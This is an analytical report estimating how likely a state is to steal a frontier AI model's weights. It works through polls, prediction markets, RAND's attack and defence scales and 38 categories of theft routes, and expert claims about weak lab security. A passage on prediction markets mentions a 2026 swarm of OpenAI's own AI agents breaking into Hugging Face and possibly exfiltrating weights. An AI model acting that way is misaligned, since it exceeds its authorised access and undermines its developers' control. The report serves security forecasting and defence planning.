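# The probability that a state steals a frontier AI model before transformative AI

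## What counts as theft, and which probability is being estimated

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A few companies, most of them American, build the leading models and sell access to them over the internet, but keep the models themselves on servers they control. Security researchers, officials and forecasters have tried to estimate how likely a foreign state, usually China, is to take a copy. Some think this has probably happened already, while others think it is hard to do and not obviously worth the effort. Part of the disagreement is about the evidence, and part arises because "theft" covers several events whose probabilities can differ greatly.

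### What a thief would be taking

A frontier AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. The result is a file of numbers that takes up terabytes (trillions of bytes). Anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

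*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy institute RAND, focuses on weights because they condense the computing power, data and unpublished methods that went into the model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models now. Running a finished model is far cheaper, and RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word). At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy.

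A thief also escapes the developer's supervision, because on its own servers it can train away the model's refusals and query the model without the company seeing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage of AI assets as the most important of the security priorities they considered. Some of the paper's writers disclose that they work for firms that would profit from more spending on AI security, though the ranking came from the participants.

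The file alone is not enough. According to RAND, a thief also needs chips for inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it) and the architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fit into). The architecture is probably the lesser obstacle, because many employees know it, an engineer can carry it in memory, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Any deployment also takes software, data-centre infrastructure and specialised staff. A state with its own AI industry has some of each, but the amount limits what it can do with the model. A modest number of chips is enough to study a stolen model and run some copies of it, while serving millions of users takes far more.

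### Secrets and distillation

Weight theft means taking a usable copy of a closed model's weights without the developer's permission. It is easy to confuse with two related events.

One is the theft of algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and know-how for building a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. An adversary that obtained the core techniques before their publication would have had no model to run, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful. Such a secret is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights can be used at once. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of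 AI companies' internal models, describes a real case in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology, but no model.

Secrets are also much smaller than weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, compares about one kilobyte of key insights with two terabytes of weights. Dean calls the gap roughly a millionfold, but the two figures differ by a factor of two billion.

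The other neighbouring event is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It copies part of the first model's ability without taking its weights. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of drawing billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Moonshot, for instance, trained its Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The companies used ordinary access channels and a grey market of intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, so they did not need to break into the servers that hold the weights.

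The definition of theft can settle the answer. RAND's list of 38 ways to attack model weights includes distillation, because the study covers mimicking the weights as well as copying them. If distillation counts as theft, and an act counts as the state's own when its government knows about it, then states have already stolen frontier models several times. There is still something to forecast only if theft means obtaining a usable copy of the weights file itself.

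### From an attempt to a headline

Four things must happen before the world hears of a state's theft. A state tries to take the weights; it succeeds; someone other than the thief detects this; and the public learns of it, including which state was responsible. The probability of the whole chain is a product:

P(public) = P(try) × P(success, given a try) × P(detection, given success) × P(publicity, given detection)

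Suppose, for illustration, that the four figures are 80%, 50%, 50% and 40%. The probability that a state steals the weights is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The probability that it steals them and the public finds out is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8%. Two forecasters who agree on all four figures can therefore give answers that differ fivefold if one is estimating the probability of theft and the other the probability of publicly attributed theft.

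Some evidence suggests that the last two steps often fail. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. Outsiders cannot check this testimony, because the cases are secret, and it concerns state attacks in general. The theft of a famous company's best model might be harder to keep quiet, since many people in the company and the government would have to know.

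In the illustration above, a successful theft stays out of the news 80% of the time, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence against theft. Someone who started with a 40% probability of theft and had seen no reports by the end of the period should lower it to (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6), or about 35%. For the most recent year or two, the absence of reports is even weaker evidence, because detection takes time.

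### The end date and the annual hazard

The forecast covers the period before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. A theft after that point would come too late to affect who develops it first. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and the probability of theft depends heavily on how long that takes.

The usual tool for this is the annual hazard, written h: the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year without a theft is 1 - h. The chance of getting through n years, if h stays the same, is (1 - h)^n. So the probability of at least one theft in n years is

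1 - (1 - h)^n

| Annual hazard | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

If the hazard of theft is 10% a year, the probability of theft before transformative AI is 19% if transformative AI is two years away and 65% if it is ten years away. If those two dates are equally likely, the overall probability is the average of the two, 42%. Averaging the dates instead, to get six years, gives 47%, which is too high because each extra year adds less to the probability than the one before it.

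The hazard can also change from year to year. It rises as models become more valuable and attackers more interested, and falls as companies improve their defences. If hᵢ is the hazard in year i, the probability of a theft within n years is 1 - (1 - h₁)(1 - h₂)...(1 - hₙ), and the main disagreement is then about whether h is rising or falling.

One way to estimate h is from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Suppose 20 secret technology programmes each ran for ten years, and spies stole once from ten of them. That is ten thefts in 200 programme-years, or 5% a year. (Strictly, the years after a programme's first theft should be left out, which would raise the estimate.) The reference class is hard to choose. A frontier AI company resembles a wartime weapons laboratory in what some governments think is at stake,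 but it resembles an ordinary software firm in how its staff work, and the two classes may suggest very different hazards.

### Whose model, and which copy

The probability also depends on whether the question concerns one named company or any company. Suppose each of four companies has a 15% chance of having its weights stolen over the period. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company is robbed is 1 - 0.85^4, or about 48%. If a single fact decides all four cases, such as whether the attacker has a certain technique, the chance stays at 15%. The true figure is presumably between the two, because the companies face the same adversaries and share some suppliers but do not defend themselves equally well. Dean reports a poll of security professionals on whether a state actor would steal a frontier American model before 2030. That question covers any American company,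 sets a date that may fall before or after transformative AI, and includes thefts that never become public.

Whether a theft should count also depends on how complete and how recent the stolen model is. Information passes through a model layer by layer, so a file with layers missing will not run as trained. An intruder who takes a third of the weights has committed a serious breach but does not have a usable copy. Chinese developers have embraced open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and researchers told CBS News that this is closing the capability gap with the United States (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, 2026). A state that steals an American model two generations out of date may therefore gain little beyond what it could download for free. Counting thefts of old models makes the probability higher but the average theft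 less consequential.

The probability most worth estimating is therefore the chance that, before transformative AI, some state takes a usable copy of a closed model from any of the leading American companies while that model is at or near the frontier. This includes thefts that nobody discovers.

### RAND's scales of attack and defence

Whether an attempt succeeds depends on how much effort the attacker puts in and how strong the defences are, and RAND grades both. Its operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, rank attacks by the people, money and time they use. Its security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank defences, and each is meant to stop attacks at the OC level with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales.

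| Level | Type of operation (OC) | People | Budget | Time | Matching defence (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Up to $1,000 | Days | Likely stops amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | 1, broadly capable | Up to $10,000 | Weeks | Likely stops most of these attacks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | About 10 | Up to $1 million | Months | Likely stops syndicates or insiders |
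| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100 | Up to $10 million | A year | Likely stops most of these operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 | Up to $1 billion | Years | Could plausibly stop most of these operations |

Insiders are people with authorised access who take or leak what they can reach. They rank at level 3 despite having little money or equipment, because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. The levels grade operations, not countries. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, so the attack a company faces depends on how highly a government prioritises stealing its model.

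The higher security levels are defined in weaker terms, and even SL5 is described only as plausibly able to stop most attacks. SL5 would also be expensive. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities with one-way hardware links and formally verified protocols for data crossing between compartments.

A security level does not translate directly into an annual hazard, which depends on the number of serious attempts as well as the quality of the defence. Dean makes the levels more exact by requiring a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching level who tries to steal the weights in under two months. Against ten independent attempts, that defence fails at least once with probability 1 - 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a barrier that stops the first may stop the next nine for the same reason, or the attacker may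 learn from each failure.

Some people think the leading American companies are effectively open to Chinese espionage. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official, told the *Financial Times* in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputes the assessments behind the newspaper's report. Others doubt that theft is so easy, or that China wants the weights so badly, since its companies can already copy much of what the models do through distillation.

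## What polls, prediction markets and scenarios say

A few groups have published estimates of the probability that someone steals a frontier model, or of a similar event. No live estimate of theft draws on more than about 40 people. The questions also differ on who the thief is, what counts as theft and whether the theft has to become public.

### Two polls of security specialists

Dean reports a poll answered by 27 of the 30 people who attended a workshop on AI security on 16 November 2024 at FAR.Labs, an office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Twenty-one agreed that before 2030 a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights from a US company", four were neutral and two disagreed.

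The 78% (21 of 27) is the share of respondents who agreed that theft would "most likely" happen, not the probability of theft. Those who agreed presumably thought the chance was more than 50%. If all 27 had put it at 60%, all 27 would have agreed without any of them thinking theft was certain. If those who agreed held probabilities between 50% and 100%, the neutral respondents were at 50%, and the two who disagreed were below 50%, the average could be anywhere from 46% to 89%. Since 21 of 27 agreed, the median respondent put the chance of theft above 50%.

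The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, made the same mistake in *Introducing LEAP*. It presented forecasts about a share of panellists as if they were probabilities of the outcome itself, and revised the text after readers pointed this out.

Ten people joined a second session, over Zoom, on 23 January 2025, and this time most questions were about probabilities. They estimated the chance that a government project with 200 top AI researchers, "even if selected to avoid this", would include at least one foreign spy or someone acting under coercion. They gave 51% for an American project and 32% for a Chinese one. If each researcher carries the same independent risk, 51% for the group works out at about 0.36% per person, since 1 - (1 - 0.0036)^200 is roughly 0.51. Dean assumes that around 1,000 employees of a leading company worked with model weights at the end of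 2024. At the same rate per person, the chance of at least one such person among them is about 97%. The chance of losing the model this way is lower, because a spy would still have to get the file out of the building.

The same group estimated a 47% chance that, if a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027, the American government would learn of the theft within a month. The chance that it would eventually learn must be higher, but the chance that the public would learn within a month must be lower, since the government might keep the theft secret.

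Other answers suggest that few of these people expected better defences to eliminate the annual risk of theft soon. In November, 17 of the 27 agreed that no company would reach SL5, RAND's highest level of defence, for its weights without both government help and a law requiring or strongly encouraging it. Fifteen disagreed that a government effort with a budget of over $100 billion could get a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months. The January group gave a 42% chance that OpenAI's giant Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028.

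Dean describes the respondents as security professionals. They know how networks fail, and so how likely an attempted theft is to succeed, but nothing suggests that they knew more than other informed people about whether China's leaders would order one. They had also chosen to spend a Saturday on AI security, which people who think the danger is exaggerated are less likely to do. The poll is decent evidence that specialists consider the companies vulnerable, but weaker evidence about whether a state will attempt a theft and succeed.

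### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of a theft is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, which a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025. It follows an American company, OpenBrain, as it automates AI research. China is short of chips and gathers what it has in a single development zone with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. China falls behind in software as OpenBrain's agents begin to speed up the company's research. In early 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's most advanced model. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that China "maintains near-parity" as a result.

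In Dean's supplement, OpenBrain's weights have only level 3 protection on RAND's scale at the time of the theft. The American government finds out within a month. Dean started from the 47% in the January poll and adjusted it upwards, reasoning that the government would by then be watching more closely. OpenBrain moves to level 4, partly by closing fast internet connections out of its data centres, and reaches level 5 by December 2027 with government help. China does not steal Agent-3 or Agent-4.

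The scenario does not include a probability of theft. It follows one path among many, and a detailed path is always unlikely as a whole. If five steps each have an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. Theft itself could still be likely, because it could happen in other ways. The scenario mainly shows that some careful forecasters found an early theft plausible enough to build a story around. It also depends partly on the polls, which Dean used to set several of its assumptions.

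In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimate that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario places the theft about 22 months after its publication. If that interval stretches by the same factor, the theft would fall roughly between May and November 2027. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the update concludes that this has probably not happened. In March 2026, traders on the betting site Manifold had given a 9% chance that China would nationalise AI research by the end of the year (*Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026*).

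The update also finds that the companies' security is behind the scenario, in which OpenBrain would have reached SL3 by now. It does not rate Anthropic or OpenAI at SL3 because they are not yet secure against current AI agents, though it allows that model weights alone may be better protected. The Chinese government is less mobilised than in the scenario, which makes an attempted theft less likely, but weaker American defences make an attempt more likely to succeed. The update does not assess the net effect.

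FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose staff worked on the scenario's original timelines. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives more weight to the lack of visible Chinese activity over the previous year, which it treats as evidence against a major Chinese role. That inference is reasonable for chip purchases or a national merger of laboratories, which are hard to hide, but much less persuasive for espionage, which states try to keep secret.

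Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the scenario before its release, thinks it includes too few thefts. He guesses that China would have stolen again, taking at least the improvements from the later stages of Agent-3's or Agent-4's training and probably the full weights. In the scenario, slow connections protect the weights because the file is very large. Greenblatt has become less confident in that protection, because models may turn out smaller than the scenario assumes and thieves may be able to compress them further. He still considers a single theft plausible, partly because progress in the scenario is so fast that there is time for only a few operations lasting months. These judgments apply to the scenario's world, where China has already decided to steal.

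### Prediction markets and their rules

In December 2024, the Metaculus question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier...* stood at 65%. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts, and the question covers weights "stolen or leaked" before 2030. Theft by a criminal gang or a leak by a disgruntled employee would count, even if the model were small or outdated. The probability should therefore be higher than that of a state stealing a frontier model. Only six people had made forecasts, so one or two newcomers could shift the figure noticeably.

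Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* covers a shorter period. Traders bet play money on whether Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attackers stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. The attack must have happened after the market opened. In May 2026 the price was 41%, with 36 traders. Here too the thief need not be a state, but thefts that the company doesn't detect or disclose don't count.

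This disclosure rule makes the price hard to interpret. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the public hears of one successful theft in five. Even if a single theft were certain, the price should be only 20%. A price of 41% makes sense only if traders expected companies to disclose thefts much more often, thought that several thefts had happened, or paid little attention to the rule.

Two automated traders did pay attention to this market. One, betting when the price was about 54%, put the probability at around 25%, because attackers would have to break in and take the weights specifically, and the company would then have to announce the theft. The other estimated 18% and bet 78 units of play money against an announcement, which alone lowered the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. When such a small bet can move the price by almost four points, the price mostly reflects the latest trades.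 The first trader also cited the timing of the theft in *AI 2027* as a reason to expect nothing in 2026, so its bet relied partly on a forecast that was itself based partly on a workshop poll.

Manifold's thinly traded market *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a...* counts only the theft of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, from a developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The thief must get either the complete weights or a copy from at least 70% of the way through training. That is close to the definition of theft that matters here, with Russia in place of China. But only three people had traded on it, and Manifold markets start at 50% by default, so its price of 50% is not evidence of even odds.

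In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On Metaculus, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...* resolves positively only if it is confirmed that the agents also exfiltrated OpenAI weights. In September 2026, 14 forecasters put the probability at 7%. If they thought a real theft had a 50% chance of being confirmed in time, their probability that the theft happened would be about 14%. Neither figure belongs in an estimate of state theft, because the thief would not be a state.

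At least one relevant Metaculus question has a known answer. On the 2022 question *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available*, 57 forecasters settled on a 1% chance that a leak or hack would release the model by the start of 2023, and it did not happen. This is mildly reassuring, but one unlikely event not happening cannot show whether forecasters can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

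### Putting the figures on one scale

The estimates cover periods of different lengths, so they need converting to annual hazards before anyone can compare them. If P is the probability over n years and the hazard is constant, then

h = 1 - (1 - P)^(1/n)

Metaculus's 65% over the five years from the start of 2025 converts to about 19% a year (1 - 0.35^(1/5)). Manifold's 41% over the eight months then left in 2026 converts to about 55% a year (1 - 0.59^(12/8)). The workshop poll gives no direct probability, but a median respondent above 50% over a little more than five years implies a hazard above 13% a year.

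| Estimate | Event | Date | People | Probability | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop poll (Dean) | A state steals frontier weights from a US company | November 2024 | 27 | Above 50% before 2030 (middle respondent) | Above 13% |
| Metaculus | Anyone steals or leaks a frontier lab's weights | December 2024 | 6 | 65% before 2030 | 19% |
| Manifold | One of four companies announces a theft by cyberattack | May 2026 | 36 | 41% before 2027 | 55% |

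The last two rows are difficult to reconcile. Almost any theft that a company announced would also count as a theft or leak on Metaculus, yet the narrower event has nearly three times the hazard. At 19% a year, the chance of any theft or leak in eight months is only about 13%, and the chance of an announced theft would be lower because companies don't disclose every theft. At 55% a year, an announcement between May 2026 and the end of 2029 would be about 95% likely.

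One possible explanation is that the risk rose between the two dates as models became more valuable. Another is that the Manifold market also counts earlier attacks that a company discloses late, back to the market's opening about two and a half years before, so the 55% reflects the chance of an announcement rather than of a new theft. A backlog of old thefts could temporarily push the rate of announcements above the rate of new thefts. But traders would have to believe in a large backlog, and it is more likely that the price was too high. Play money gives people little reason to correct a mistake, and a market about a dramatic event attracts people who find the event plausible. Even the more sceptical automated trader's estimate of 18% over the same eight months is equivalent to 26% a year.

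Such a price also goes out of date quickly. At a constant 55% a year, the chance of an announcement in the last four weeks of 2026 would be about 6%. So if no company has announced anything by December, a trader who thought in May that 41% was right should give a much lower figure, even if their view of the danger hasn't changed.

Without the Manifold price, the estimates give a hazard of roughly 13% to 19% a year. These may be too high, because some of the Metaculus figure reflects leaks, thefts by criminals and thefts of old models, and the workshop's respondents were probably more worried than equally informed people who stayed away. But 13% may also be too low, because it is the least that the middle respondent can have believed, and some of those who agreed may have been close to certain. A hazard of 10% to 20% a year is a fair reading of the published numbers. At that rate, the chance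 of theft is 19% to 36% if transformative AI is two years away and 41% to 67% if it is five years away. These figures rest on a few dozen people's judgement, so a good count of past cases or direct evidence about the companies' defences should be able to change them substantially.

### Expert panels and the record of long-range forecasts

A larger and better-chosen sample would help. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, would be the obvious source, but no published estimate of weight theft is known from them or from a standing expert panel. The closest substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's survey of May and June 2026, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government limits on AI releases, but not stolen weights. The median expert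 gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. An earlier survey covered security and geopolitics, where a question about weight theft would have fitted.

Other experts have expressed concern without giving a probability. Participants in a January 2026 discussion, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), thought that many laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or start-up. On a related question, Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, has estimated a 73% chance that China will have a model on a par with Anthropic's Claude Fable by March 2027. If that is right, stealing today's best American model would save China months of development rather than years, which makes the theft somewhat less attractive.

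Research on expert judgement gives only limited grounds for trusting forecasts several years ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues evaluated predictions experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no initial advantage. The paper acknowledges that the samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think.

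As with nuclear proliferation, technical knowledge helps in judging what a state could do to steal model weights, and the state's intentions are partly hidden. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of being accurate, and AI changes quickly. They also expected expertise to help most where experts learn whether their earlier predictions were right. A meteorologist finds out the next day, but someone who forecasts secret thefts may never find out, and so has little opportunity to discover that their estimates are consistently too high or too low.

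People also tend to underestimate how fast a risk adds up. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who answers 50% for five years, 60% for ten and 60% again for 25. With a constant hazard, 50% over five years should become 75% over ten and 97% over 25. The Metaculus forecasters who gave 65% for the period before 2030 might well have said 70% or 75% if the question had run to 2035, although a constant hazard gives 88%. So the annual hazard implied by a person's forecast tends to be lower when the question covers a longer period. This may account for a little of the gap between Metaculus and Manifold.

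Forecasts about AI itself have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecaster expected the best model to score 88% on a test of fixing software bugs, but the actual score was 81%. Forecasters underestimated the score on a test of hacking skill. Superforecasters have also had trouble over longer periods. By the time *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* appeared, participants in a large tournament on existential risk had already missed on the price of computing power and the cost of the most expensive training run. Such errors matter for the probability of theft because, if AI advances faster than forecasters expect, a state has fewer years to steal a model before transformative AI arrives but a stronger reason to try in each of them.

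## How well the leading AI companies are defended

Any forecast of theft depends on how easily a state could get into a leading AI company and copy a model. Some prominent people think Chinese spies are already inside these companies. Others accept that the companies could not stop a determined state today, but think they could defend their weights much better if they spent more on security.

### The claim that China is already inside

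In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on social media that OpenAI and its American rivals had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He assumed that they were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading all their research and code every night. He gave no evidence except how easy he thought the spying would be. He was arguing with another investor, Vinod Khosla, who had defended OpenAI's decision to publish less of its research (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*). Andreessen concluded that the government should nationalise OpenAI at once, then clarified that he didn't want this and was really attacking the secrecy. His firm, a16z, made a similar argument two years later in *Ben Horowitz* (2026), which called it "always a delusion" that Google and OpenAI could keep secrets while employing so many Chinese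 nationals. People who want AI companies to release their models openly have a motive to believe that secrecy is hopeless. Andreessen's remark therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence, though he may still be right.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a longer case in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. He argues that American companies are handing China the secrets of advanced AI "on a silver platter". He claims that the best intelligence services can get into almost anything if they care enough, that AI companies protect themselves about as well as an ordinary start-up, and that China will make AI its top intelligence target once it understands what is at stake. If all of this is true when the most powerful models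 arrive, China will probably steal them.

Aschenbrenner supports the first premise with public cases, including the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the American government. His evidence that the companies are poorly defended comes partly from what he saw in San Francisco, where people gossiped about research at parties and thousands of employees had access to important secrets. He also cites Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework, which had security levels from 0 to 4. He thought a company needed at least level 4 to have a chance against a leading state's priority operations, and he says Google DeepMind admitted to being at level 0. On the odds of theft, he cites one unnamed security expert, who thought that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably take the weights of a truly powerful model if this were its top priority. The expert thought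 that getting the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project.

He was less worried about the theft of 2024's model weights than his language suggests. He thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China and that algorithmic secrets were the urgent problem. He also thought China's leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of advanced AI, so for the time being the companies only had to withstand ordinary economic espionage. He believed they could learn to do this, and he warned against fatalism. His main prediction was that the companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but the prediction is hard to check because Chinese researchers may have discovered the same methods themselves.

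For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris (2025), who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They also toured a data centre containing AI chips for a large cloud company. They conclude that all the frontier companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party.

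A former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence gave Harris and Harris the same assessment. They don't define penetration, though, and the term would presumably cover an informant who can read a company's internal messages but has no way to take a model. They also think it wise to assume that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret the American companies have. They infer this from how easy the secrets are to steal, and say they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received them.

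A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws involving model weights. One could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers unnoticed. He said that managers and the security team knew about the flaws but left them open for months, and he did not know whether anyone had since fixed them. His account is specific and alarming, but it comes from one person and describes one company at an earlier date.

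In an earlier investigation, between 2022 and early 2024, insiders told Harris and Harris that states were "regularly" stealing the weights of leading models. If so, the event that forecasters are trying to predict has already happened several times. But the insiders are anonymous, and the brothers name no model, date or thief. The public cases they cite as support involve phishing, stolen trade secrets and a stolen Microsoft key, but no frontier model. One researcher told them of a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did. Employees can rarely know what a foreign intelligence service has obtained, even though they know how weak their own systems are. Their testimony makes a past theft somewhat more likely, but much less so than a single documented case would.

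The data-centre visit mainly revealed a weakness to sabotage, which is a different problem from model theft. An attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could have closed a $2 billion facility for at least six months. In the interviews, a senior researcher said that well over half of the researchers at frontier companies were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers described how China pressures people through relatives at home, which gives the Chinese government a way to recruit insiders. The interviews do not establish how often this has worked at an AI company.

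The three accounts also overlap. Aschenbrenner quotes Andreessen, and Harris and Harris cite Aschenbrenner, so treating them as three separate findings would count some opinions twice. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) makes the more modest claim that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely targeting" American AI companies, which would be true even if every attempt had failed. There is good evidence that the companies' defences in 2024 and early 2025 were poor by the standards of a defence project, moderate evidence that China had obtained some of their secrets, and weak evidence that any state had taken a frontier model's weights.

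### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND studied the problem more systematically in 2024, interviewing 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Its researchers listed the routes by which an attacker could reach a model's weights, and looked for a real case of each route being used successfully against any digital system. Where they found no public case, they kept the route if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of cases that were not public. The final list had 38 routes in nine categories.

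| Kind of route | Number | Did the experts agree on how feasible it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code on the company's machines | 4 | Mostly |
| Misusing existing accounts and passwords | 4 | Mostly |
| Undermining the system that controls access | 4 | Mostly |
| Going around the main defences, for example to a less protected copy | 3 | Mostly |
| Attacks specific to AI, including distillation | 5 | They agreed that it was very uncertain |
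| Reaching isolated networks or intercepting signals | 3 | No |
| Physical access, up to armed break-in or military takeover | 7 | No |
| Compromising suppliers | 3 | No |
| Recruiting, coercing or planting people | 5 | No |

The experts scored the feasibility of each route from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of the five levels of attacker. Eight routes were feasible at OC4, the level of a standard operation by a leading cyber-capable state, or at OC5, but probably out of reach for anyone below OC4. A company that prepares only for criminals may therefore never have considered those eight. Up to 30 routes are open to some less capable attacker, so a state would often not need its most advanced techniques.

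The scores don't measure a leading AI company's chance of losing a model. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology firm with SL1 security, the lowest level, and the leading AI companies are better defended than that. An attack also counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. If a theft took three steps and each had an 80% chance of success, the whole operation would succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). But an attacker who fails on one route can try another, and a strong defence against hackers doesn't prevent bribery. RAND also thought its list probably understated the danger, because states have techniques that outside experts don't know about. A state that already has the tools and staff also pays far less than the full cost of each new operation.

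RAND's recommendations become much more demanding at the higher levels. SL2 is mostly good standard practice, and its design does not consider insiders. SL3 requires companies to cut the number of people with access to the weights, make the rest work through restricted software, and have two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. At SL5 a company would also keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, supervise everyone who came near the weights, and buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or make its own. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

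The experts disagreed most about the levels that matter most for state theft. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also said the weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access to them, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. The experts had relevant experience, some of it in government, so their disagreement is a reason not to be very sure what a company at SL3 or SL4 could withstand.

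### What the companies say they can stop

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 it began applying the third, ASL-3, to its most capable models. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop attackers such as criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies. Its scope does not cover highly sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, such as a Chinese operation to steal its models.

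Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk. Its summary lists controls against weight theft among the measures for keeping such weapons from individuals and small groups with limited resources. The company rates that risk as "very low but not negligible". The rating may well be right, but it has little bearing on state theft, because a state doesn't need a stolen model to make a known chemical weapon and would want one for other reasons.

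According to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current safety policy, said that the steps needed to keep states from stealing model weights would be "extreme". He said a company could hardly take them soon while still developing AI at high speed. Many people had read Anthropic's earlier policy as a promise to either protect its most powerful future models from states or stop developing them. The February 2026 revision made this a recommendation for the whole industry. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to meet such a standard within about two years without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree.

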